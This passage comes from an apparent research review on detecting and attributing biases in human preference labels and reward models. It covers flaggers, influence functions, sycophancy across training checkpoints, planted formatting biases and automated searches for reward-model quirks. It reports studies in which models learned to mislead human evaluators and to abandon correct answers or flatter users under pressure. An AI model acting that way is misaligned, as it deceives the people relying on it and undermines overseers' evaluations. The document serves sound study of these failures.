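Even a flagger that is wrong half the time cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 100. All these figures are somewhat too high because Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound. A more exact calculation gives about 130 labels with a perfect flagger and 54,000 without one. A learner who checks the evidence after every label and stops once it is strong enough would need about 57 flagged labels on average.

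### A cost rather than an impossibility

Gaikwad's lower bound on the loss falls exponentially as the number of samples, $n$, grows. In the example, the bound drops below a hundredth of $\gamma$ after about 790 prompts, and every further 570 prompts lower it by another factor of ten. Gaikwad presents the bound as an impossibility result, but the theorem doesn't support the abstract's claim that any learning algorithm needs "exponentially many samples" to find out which answer is better.

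The number of prompts needed for a given target is proportional to $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, both in the lower bound and with a perfect flagger. As in a simple test, halving the bias quadruples the number of prompts, while halving the share of biased prompts doubles it. Rare and subtle biases therefore take many prompts to detect, but a test with enough prompts will detect them.

The lower bound also doesn't show that a flagger helps. In the proof, the learner sees each prompt before deciding whether to ask for a label, so the bound applies even to a learner who recognizes every biased prompt on sight. Only the comparison with pooling shows the benefit of a flagger.

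In a third theorem, on imperfect flaggers, Gaikwad wrongly assumes that the share of flagged prompts that are biased can't exceed the share of biased prompts that the flagger catches. For example, if a flagger catches 60% of the biased prompts and raises no false alarms, 100% of the prompts it flags are biased. The inequality fails whenever a flagger marks fewer prompts than there are biased ones. The resulting formula correctly increases the number of prompts the learner must draw when the flagger misses some, but it leaves out false alarms, which cause the whole increase in the table.

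The model's simplest and least realistic assumption is that labels on ordinary prompts are coin flips. Raters usually favour the better answer, but nobody knows exactly how often, so a tester who pools real labels has no known rate to compare with and can't recognize a shift of half a percentage point. The mixed-pair bias statistic from an earlier section has a similar weakness, because a 60% lean on 5% of prompts moves it by only 0.02.

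Knowing where the labels lean also isn't enough to determine which answer is better. In one version of the model, biased raters choose the better answer with probability $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$, so a learner who knows this can pick the answer that fewer raters choose. On a real prompt, though, a 60% majority may favor the worse answer because of bias, or it may be a sound but narrow majority for the better one.

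### Why difficult prompts set off the same alarms

Gaikwad proposes three kinds of flagger but doesn't test them. For the first, the tester trains a preference model, measures its residuals (the gaps between its predictions and the labels) on separate prompts, and trains a classifier to predict where they are large.

If raters choose one answer 90% of the time and the model correctly predicts 90%, the average residual is 0.18. If raters split evenly, even a perfect model has an average residual of 0.5. Large residuals therefore mark prompts whose labels are hard to predict, often because the prompts are difficult. A bias that most raters share makes the labels more predictable, so a preference model trained on them will learn the bias and have small residuals where the bias is strongest.

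The second proposal is to train two preference models on separate views of the data and flag the prompts on which they disagree. If the two views are random halves of the same labels, both models will learn any bias the raters share, so they will agree on the prompts it affects. They may easily disagree by chance on difficult prompts, where the evidence is weak. The comparison works better if there is reason to think one of the models is free of the bias, for example because its labels came from experts who had time to check the answers.

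Counting disagreements between the raters themselves leads to the same problem, as four constructed cases show.

| Prompts | Raters choosing the better answer | Chance that two raters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, with sound labels | 90% | 18% |
| Difficult | 50% | 50% |
| Easy, but all raters share a bias | 10% | 18% |
| Easy, but half the raters have the bias | 50% | 50% |

The average residual of a perfectly fitted model matches the last column, so neither signal distinguishes a strong shared bias from sound labels on an easy prompt. Both flag the prompts where half the raters are biased, but they flag difficult prompts just as strongly.

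Gaikwad's third proposal is to collect extra labels after changing something that shouldn't affect them. For the price question, a tester could show raters the same two answers under two versions of the prompt, one where the user thinks the price is back where it started and one where the user thinks it is 4% lower. If the question is merely difficult, raters should choose the correct answer about equally often in both versions. If they choose it 80% of the time when the user believes it and 45% when the user doesn't, they are favouring agreement. Different raters should see the two versions, so nobody recognizes the question.

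This flagger can separate difficulty from a bias towards agreement, but it needs many labels. As the previous section showed, even a 60% lean takes about 190 labels to detect, so a tester would usually have to combine many similar prompts rather than judge each one separately. The flagger also misses biases that the change doesn't affect. For example, raters who make the popular mistake themselves will choose the wrong answer in both versions.

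To detect those errors, the tester needs adjudicated labels, which come from people with the time, expertise and sources to establish which answer is better. Gaikwad suggests using a held-out set of these labels to estimate $\varepsilon$ on the flagged prompts. Adjudicated labels separate the easy prompts with sound labels from the easy prompts with a shared bias, because raters choose the better answer 90% of the time on the first kind and 10% on the second. The tester can then check whether the raters favour agreement by splitting their errors by whether the better answer agrees with the user, as in the first section.

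### What raters disagree about

Raters also disagree for reasons other than difficulty or bias. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise from informative disagreement, which arises because raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how common each kind is in two datasets that keep every rater's label. MultiPref has four raters for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where every preference was slight. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair.

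| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Errors in an answer are the cause of disagreement closest to task difficulty, because some raters miss a mistake that others notice. Errors contributed to disagreement on at most a quarter of the pairs that raters disagreed about. Flagging prompts by disagreement would therefore mostly find prompts on which people want different lengths and formats.

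The researchers had to infer these causes from the answers, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). A label also doesn't show whether a rater wanted the longer answer or mistook its length for substance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error, which is plausible for formatting but less certain for length.

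A reward model's scores are a poor guide to where raters disagree. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave the higher-scoring answer an 84% chance of winning on average when raters agreed, and still gave it 76% when most raters had called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues detected disagreement better with reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Given a random pair that raters disagreed on and a random pair that they agreed on, such a model is 16 percentage points more likely than a standard one to identify which pair they disagreed on.

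### Tracing a lean to particular labels

A tester with a small trusted set of comparisons can search for labels that conflict with it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how the reward model would change if a single training label counted slightly more. A label's influence is:

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

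Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the reward model's error on label $i$, which measures how that error responds to small changes in the model's parameters. $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of its error on the trusted comparisons, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training error. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would increase the reward model's error on the trusted comparisons.

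The trusted set determines which bias the method looks for. To find a length bias, the researchers used 2,629 pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which raters preferred the less sycophantic one.

They then planted biases in two training sets of 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in one set to favour the longer answer, and 4.17% in the other to favour the answer that language models had rated more sycophantic. The table shows how well three methods found the flipped labels. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5. False alarms are the share of unflipped labels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the flipped ones.

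| Method | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | False alarms, length | False alarms, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 34% | 51% |
| Low predicted probability | 0.616 | 0.585 | 64% | 70% |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 | 67% | 72% |

Flagging labels that the reward model gives a low probability is essentially the residual method, and it did only slightly better than guessing. Two methods that compared the model's internal activity on the training pairs and the trusted pairs did no better.

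Influence functions did much better, but most of the labels they flagged were still false alarms. At the 80% setting, about 14% of the flagged labels in the length experiment would be flipped, compared with 6.6% of the whole dataset. For sycophancy, the share would rise only from 4.2% to 6.4%. By the formula behind the first table, focusing on flagged prompts would cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about five for length and just over two for sycophancy. A stricter threshold would raise the share of flipped labels among those flagged but miss more of the flipped labels overall.

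The length result is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose which labels to flip by length alone. The longer answer won 57% of the pairs in their validation data. If the training data were similar, a tester could reach an AUC of about 0.7 without any model, by flagging every label that favoured the longer answer. There is no such shortcut for sycophancy, but it is harder to define. The language models' sycophancy ratings correlated at 0.56 with people's, and two people's ratings correlated at only 0.62 with each other.

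Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on the original labels, without any planted bias. They took the 100 labels that conflicted most with the preference for concise answers and asked people to judge those pairs again. The new judges considered 47 of the 100 labels wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample. They judged 15 of the flagged pairs to be ties, compared with 18 of the random ones. If the method had mainly found difficult pairs, more of them would probably have been ties, so this is modest evidence that it found something other than difficulty. But 38 of the flagged labels were correct. A label that rightly favours a longer answer also conflicts with a trusted set in which the shorter answer always wins.

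This makes it risky to correct flagged labels automatically. In the length experiment, the researchers flipped the most suspicious 9.84% of labels and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 45% to 38% where they had preferred the longer one. The retrained model therefore chose the shorter answer 62% of the time even when raters had preferred the longer one. The correction had made the model favour short answers in general and hardly improved its ability to tell which answer raters preferred. It favoured short answers even more than a model trained on the original labels did, which resembles the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues suspected in recent reward models.

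The trusted set can be small but has to resemble the training data. Fifty pairs were enough to detect the planted bias. When the researchers took the trusted pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the AUC fell to 0.620, about the same as for the residual method.

### Features that predict what raters choose

Influence functions require the tester to suspect a particular bias. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead search the answers for any differences that predict the raters' choices.

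Their method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference using about four of 32 features learned from the dataset. A language model reads examples of each feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep the description only if it matches the feature on new pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

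The method found large effects when applied to seven datasets. In Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. Some preferences reversed between datasets. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. A developer who combines these datasets may therefore be training on contradictory labels.

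The features also show which pairs are responsible. In Chatbot Arena, the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature often contain a proper refusal of a toxic request and an answer that complied. The researchers flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the flagged labels changed the reward model's behaviour. However, the researchers had to read the examples to judge that the voters were wrong, because the method couldn't determine this.

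Reading the examples can also explain away an apparent bias. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism seemed an unlikely reason. The examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The labels were reasonable, but a reward model could still learn from them to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

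Movva and colleagues point out that their features only correlate with raters' choices and may not cause them. The features also don't capture everything that matters, since they predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. More importantly for separating bias from difficulty, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method therefore can't reveal whether raters in Anthropic's data penalized uncertainty on questions where the confident answer was wrong. To find out, a tester would have to check the feature it found on adjudicated pairs.

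### Raters who differ from one another

When half the raters have a bias, the labels on a single prompt look like those on a difficult prompt. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by comparing each rater's choices across many prompts, since a biased rater favors the same kind of response each time.

The Community Alignment data record which rater gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how strongly each rater favoured each feature. They assumed that the strength of this preference varies across raters around the dataset's average for that feature, with a standard deviation $\tau$. The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with a $\tau$ of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

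A large $\tau$ shows that raters differ, but not that any are biased. A preference for paragraphs, for example, is surely a matter of taste. If all raters shared a bias equally, $\tau$ would be zero and the bias would appear only in the average. To identify biased raters, a tester would have to give them adjudicated pairs and see whose errors consistently favour one feature. This takes about 190 labels per person, so it is practical only for raters who do a lot of work. Even then, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would wrongly flag about 50 of every 1,000 unbiased raters.

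### Raters who change over time

A rater's own judgement may also shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose arithmetic for a shared bias appeared in the first section, hypothesize that sustained distress leads raters to reward answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They have proposed an audit to look for this but haven't yet collected any data.

The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for such answers grows with the amount of distressing material the rater has seen. Testing it requires records of who labelled what and when, which companies generally keep private. When only timestamps and prompts are available, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using the share of recent prompts that were sensitive and the length of a work session as rough measures of strain. If preferences stay stable after allowing for changes in topic, model version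 and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

Shared working conditions would make the shift both more widespread and harder to measure. In one example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. If each rater provides one label, the dataset holds only as much information as 48 independent labels. The 95% margin of error is then about 14 percentage points, far too wide to reveal the example's 3-point shift. Adding raters to the same groups would hardly narrow the margin, so the dataset would need raters from other groups.

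Outsiders could run the part of the audit that examines models instead of raters. This part uses 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how much it validates before suggesting help. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3 8B. GPT-4o supplied the ratings for the new preference comparisons used to train that model, so the pilot can test whether the measures detect a change in style, but not whether human strain caused it.

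Even with full records, a drift during a shift could have other causes. Tired raters may make more random mistakes, and the prompts may get harder if a company sends difficult work to raters who have finished the easy tasks. A company could separate these explanations by inserting adjudicated pairs at random points in each rater's work, some where the more validating answer is better and some where it is worse. Tiredness would lower accuracy on both kinds, while the proposed bias would lower it only where the validating answer is worse. Harder prompts elsewhere in the queue would not affect accuracy on these pairs.

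## Was it the feedback? Comparing training stages

The tests described so far can show that an assistant leans one way, but not that preference labels caused the lean. The simplest check is to run the same test on the base model. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) did this for political bias in three families of open models. The base models were close to neutral overall, and the versions trained as assistants were clearly further left.

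Preference labels are only one difference between an assistant and its base model, so a gap in bias between the two may not come from the raters' politics. The assistant also learned to imitate many example dialogues, and part of its reward may have come from automatic checks. Testers often change the prompt too, because assistants are built for a chat format and base models for continuing a text.

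Base models are also harder to measure. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that base models often write incoherent text or ignore instructions, which could make a bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a base model picks the left-wing option 70% of the time when it responds to the question, but half of its answers are effectively coin flips. Its measured rate would be 60%. If training as an assistant only taught it to respond to the question every time, the rate would rise to 70% without any change in its bias. The problem is worse for checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from early in pretraining. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer even when given five worked examples.

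Prompt format can have a large effect. Laubrock asked open models whether a person or an AI had written a text. On textbook summaries, the sensitivity (d') of Gemma 3 12B fell from 1.64 in the base model to 0.27 in the assistant with its chat format. With the base model's plain prompt, the assistant's d' was 0.68, so the format accounted for almost a third of the apparent drop. But when Yao and colleagues put base models into the chat format and took assistants out of it, the change neither created nor removed sycophancy.

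Comparing a base model with an assistant can also hide an effect. Yao and colleagues found that post-training (all the training after pretraining) multiplied a model's lead for its preferred answer by 2 to 20. A user's suggestion then changes fewer answers, even if the model gives it as much weight as before. A lower flip rate in the assistant is therefore weak evidence that its training made it less sycophantic.

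### People judging answers before and after

Comparing a model just before and just after it is optimized against a reward removes most of these problems. In an early study of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied reinforcement learning to models that had already learned to imitate examples. People judged whether the answers were correct without knowing which version had written them. They had three minutes for each question about a long passage and ten minutes for each programming problem.

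| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, human judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the answers after training, although the share of correct answers barely rose. The last two columns include only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase in approval isn't due to the later model failing on different questions.

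The evaluators spent at least as much time on the later model's answers, so careless rating probably doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the passage answers. On the programming problems, they spent slightly longer on the later model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each experiment did worse with the later model, so the increase in errors didn't come from a few gullible people.

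Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models got better at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

In the programming experiment, however, the reward came from passing the two simplest available tests, not from preference labels. The researchers chose those tests because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similar ones. The experiment shows what happens when a reward misses the same errors that people miss. Only the experiments with passages connect the effect to human judgements, and they don't show which errors in those judgements were responsible.

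More recent studies cover many more checkpoints by replacing the human judges with automatic scoring. They can show at which stage a model starts deferring to users, but not whether its answers would mislead people.

### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training. Yang and colleagues, whose overall finding appears in an earlier section, used three such model families. The table shows the models' sycophancy scores at each stage, where "imitation" means training on example dialogues.

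| Test and model | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandons correct answers, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answers, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Agrees with opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
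| Agrees with opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Validates or avoids challenging the user, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In the last three rows, almost all of the increase occurred during the imitation stage. OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most in its final training stage, where the reward comes from automatic checks rather than preferences.

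Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the imitation checkpoints already had at least 92% of the models' scores after preference training. This comparison understates some changes, since a model that scores 72% before any post-training already has most of its final score. Tülu 3's log odds of agreeing with an opinion rose by 0.77 during imitation and by 0.72 during preference training, so in that case the two stages contributed about equally. The conclusion still holds for most of the other rows.

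Different tests of the same model can give different results. Blank and colleagues found that preference training raised the share of correct answers that OLMo 3 abandoned by 20 percentage points, but the table shows a rise of only 3.3 points. Blank and colleagues challenged the model's multiple-choice answers once. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, ending with a citation, which may have been enough to make the model give way at any stage of training. Both studies, and a third by Yao and colleagues, found that Tülu 3 models gave way slightly less after preference training. Whether preference training increases sycophancy therefore seems to depend on the developer's data and methods.

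The answer also depends on which behaviour the tester means. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to a claim in the prompt, and give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The base model and its assistant ranked two kinds of claim in the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons. But when the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could test mostly kept their answers, while the released assistants gave up more than half of their least firmly held correct answers. This behaviour was already present after imitation training in both model families with a checkpoint from that stage.

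Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training and found that most models abandoned answers under pressure before post-training began. One reason is that developers now often include instructions and dialogues late in pretraining. When OLMo 3's training began to include such data, the effect of an opposing opinion on how often the model abandoned its answer rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. In Apertus, another open model, the effect was only 10 points at the end of pretraining and 27 after imitation. A base model may therefore already have learned some of an assistant's habits, which makes it a poor control.

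A stable average can also hide changes on particular questions. Huang and Cai measured how well each checkpoint predicts which moral questions the final model gives way on under pressure. A score of 0 means the checkpoint adds nothing to what its answers without pressure already predict, and 1 means the prediction is perfect. For the conversational version of OLMo 3, the score was 0.53 after imitation and 0.92 after preference training. For the version trained to reason at length, the scores were 0.89 and 0.91. Later checkpoints resemble the final model more, but this can't explain why preference training raised the score so much more in the conversational version.

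The bias may depend on the content of the preference data. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), the conversational version learned from comparisons of chat answers, and the reasoning version from comparisons of strong and weak reasoning. In larger models from the same family, the study found that a bias towards harmless options appeared during preference training in the conversational version but never appeared in the reasoning version. The two versions also went through different imitation training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

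### A tilt that arrived with imitation

To study one such change in detail, Laubrock had the six pairs of base models and assistants judge German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, some written by people and some by AI. Many models gave the same answer to almost every text, so Laubrock calculated d' from the probabilities they assigned to the two answers.

The models' internal activity contained the information needed to tell human from AI texts. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity, separated the two with a median d' of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well. The models' own answers, however, were mostly near chance, and some models ranked the texts the wrong way round, as GPT-5.4-mini did in the pilot work.

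With the same plain prompt, post-training lowered d' by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d' fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The evidence is stronger for the average decrease than for a decrease in any particular model, because d' fell with all three of Laubrock's prompt wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations.

Laubrock used checkpoints from two of the families to trace the change on the textbook summaries. OLMo 2's d' fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during imitation training and was −0.44 in the final model. Apertus's d' fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during imitation training and then stayed there. Preference training came later and barely changed either score. Other texts and a third family mostly showed the same pattern, but the conversational version of OLMo 3 got worse at judging chats only during preference training.

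To find out what had changed inside the two models, Laubrock copied internal activity from one checkpoint into another as both processed the same prompt. From the middle layers onward, copying the activity at the words of the text did not change the judgement. Copying the activity at the question and answer cue after the text transferred most or all of the change in judgement. The assistants still represented the difference between human and AI texts, but used it differently when they answered. In Apertus, the earlier layers also represented the text itself somewhat differently.

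Post-training also made most of the models react more strongly to information in the prompt. Changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should raise an ideal judge's log odds of answering "AI" by 2.8. It raised the base models' log odds by 0.2 to 1.4 and those of five of the six assistants by 3.7 to 10.9, partly because the assistants' log odds were more extreme in general. A tester could easily mistake this stronger reaction for a desire to please.

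Imitation helped on another task, in which Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could read the right answer from every base model almost perfectly, but OLMo 2's answers had a d' of only 0.80 and Apertus's were inverted, at −0.88. After imitation, OLMo 2's d' rose to 3.36 and Apertus's to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements perfectly.

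The examples that the models imitated may explain why one judgement improved and the other got worse. Laubrock searched the OLMo 2 and Apertus data and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text.

In OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of the assistants' systematic error on authorship was present before the preference labels were used. A tester who compared only the base and final models could have blamed those labels for it. Human feedback could still have contributed, though. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the imitation data for open models. A bias that appears during imitation could therefore come from the preferences of people who rated a different model.

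### The same training with different labels

Checkpoints show when a tilt appeared, but not what in the data caused it. To find the cause, a researcher can repeat the training and change only the labels. Laubrock did this with the OLMo 2 base model, using 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 added judgements of whether a news article was written by a person or an AI. Depending on the version, the labels on these judgements were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from AI. One control version had no added judgements, and another had an unrelated question about the same articles. The table shows the resulting d' for each version.

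| Texts in the test | None added | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgements of whether news and textbooks were AI-written, but made its judgements of chat messages worse than chance. The features that indicate AI writing in the news indicate human writing in these chats. A probe trained on the base model using only news also did worse than chance on the chats, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the newly trained model's answers. Correct labels can therefore produce a consistent error on a kind of text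 they didn't cover, so finding such an error doesn't show that the raters were biased.

The experiment shows that a few labels can set the direction of a model's answers, but it doesn't explain the decline in the published OLMo 2 model. If ordinary conversations were the cause, the version without added judgements should have declined too, and it didn't. However, it was trained on only about 2% of the original conversations, and its training adjusted far fewer parameters.

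Laubrock altered the labels used for imitation training, and Blank and colleagues did the equivalent for preference training with the label reversal described in an earlier section. Both versions used the same prompts, answers and amount of training, so the direction of the labels must have caused the large difference in sycophancy. But a large model wrote the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected answers, so reversing the labels reversed every difference between the two models, and we can't tell from this result alone which difference mattered.

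Blank and colleagues therefore trained 15 more models with answers from different pairs of writers. The ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Larger writers tended to be more sycophantic, so some other trait of large models could still be partly responsible. When OLMo 3 only imitated the preferred answers, without comparing them with rejected ones, its sycophancy rose by less than half as much. When Tülu 3 learned from answers by OLMo 3's two writers in place of its original preference pairs, its sycophancy more than doubled instead of falling slightly.

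Similar experiments keep the data the same and change the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the assistant Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one set of benchmark tasks in three ways. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.034 after imitation and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization gave a pattern similar to reinforcement learning. The model had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, and another round slightly reduced the gap, while imitation nearly removed it. The result therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning made the model overconfident here, but it does show that confidence can depend on the training method even when no rater has rewarded a confident tone.

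A comparison of training methods should use the same source of solutions as well as the same problems. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) also compares methods on a single set of problems, but the model trained by imitation learned from a larger model's correct solutions, while the one trained by reinforcement learning learned from its own attempts. A difference in their confidence could come from the source of the solutions rather than the training method.

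### Planting a bias of known strength

The clearest evidence that biased preference labels can cause a tilt comes from adding the bias on purpose. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in this formatting. They always labelled the formatted answer as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted answer in 200 new pairs of this kind.

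| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to move the preference for lists by 20 points. Each figure has a margin of error of up to seven points, so the smallest amount of bold text may have had no effect.

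The biased pairs made up less than 1% of the data, but they were the only pairs that contained the formatting, so no other label contradicted them. In ordinary preference data, some answers with lists lose because they are worse, and those labels would reduce the bias. A tester who finds that a reward model prefers lists 75% of the time therefore can't use the table to work out how many of its training labels were biased.

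Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies. With direct preference optimization, an assistant that already used a lot of bold text and lists used even more. This happened even with the reward model that had no planted bias, so the planted labels caused only the additional increase seen with the other reward models. Adding pairs with bold text increased bold text, and adding pairs of both kinds increased both bold text and lists.

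The bias grew further when the policy kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training. After one round with 20,000 prompts, a policy trained this way used about as much of the formatting as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch, and it used more after later rounds. Reinforcement learning also produced more of the formatting than training on the single batch did.

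## Searching for tilts nobody has named

Most of the tests so far start with a suspected feature, such as length or flattery, so a tilt that nobody suspects goes untested. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem for preference labels by searching the data for features that predict raters' choices. Researchers have also automated the search for biases in reward models, using language models to suggest features and build the pairs that test them.

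### How the search works

The search compares the reward model with a reference judge, usually a strong language model that stands in for careful human judgement. A feature counts as a bias if adding it to answers raises the reward model's score but makes the judge like the answers less. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, write this as two conditions on a feature $A$:

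$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad J(A) = P(\text{judge prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_0) < 0.5$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_0$ are a counterfactual pair of answers to the prompt $x$, with and without the feature, and $r$ is the reward model's score.

They tested one reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge. They ran a separate search for each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or the assistant's political opinions, because a reward model may reward a feature in one kind of answer and penalize it in another.

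For each topic, six open language models answered a set of prompts, and Skywork scored the answers. Another language model read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggested features that were more common among the high-scoring ones. The researchers didn't tell it they were looking for reward model biases, so that it wouldn't just list well-known ones. They merged similar suggestions to get 64 candidates.

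GPT-5 mini then added each feature to existing answers, changing as little else as possible. The search kept the 16 features that best combined a high $R$ with a low $J$, and a language model wrote four variations on each. After five rounds, the search had tested 320 candidates per topic and kept ten.

The variations can lead to features that none of the original answers had. On the political topic, one answer contained a typo, so the first candidates included spelling mistakes. Skywork penalized these, and penalized the next variation, repeated words, even more. But it rewarded extra spacing between words, and the search arrived at three spaces between all words, which was not among the first candidates.

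To test what the first step might miss, Wang and colleagues changed a reward model's scores to favor lists, headers or openings such as "Sure". The language model could suggest the right feature even when random noise largely hid the preference. It did best when a moderate share of the answers had the feature, and it can't detect a feature that appears in none of them. These success rates are rough because each setting had only ten runs.

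### Why a search needs fresh data

Testing hundreds of candidate features makes false discoveries almost certain. Suppose none of 320 features affects a reward model's choices, and a tester tries each one on 100 pairs. On average, the top-scoring feature will still win about 64 of its 100 comparisons, which looks like a strong tilt. On 100 fresh pairs, it will win about 50. The pairs used to select a feature therefore can't show that its tilt is real or how large it is.

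Requiring the judge to prefer answers without the feature gives less protection against false discoveries than it seems to. Most odd additions make an answer worse, so the judge will rightly prefer answers without them. A chance result in the feature's favor from the reward model is then enough to produce a false discovery.

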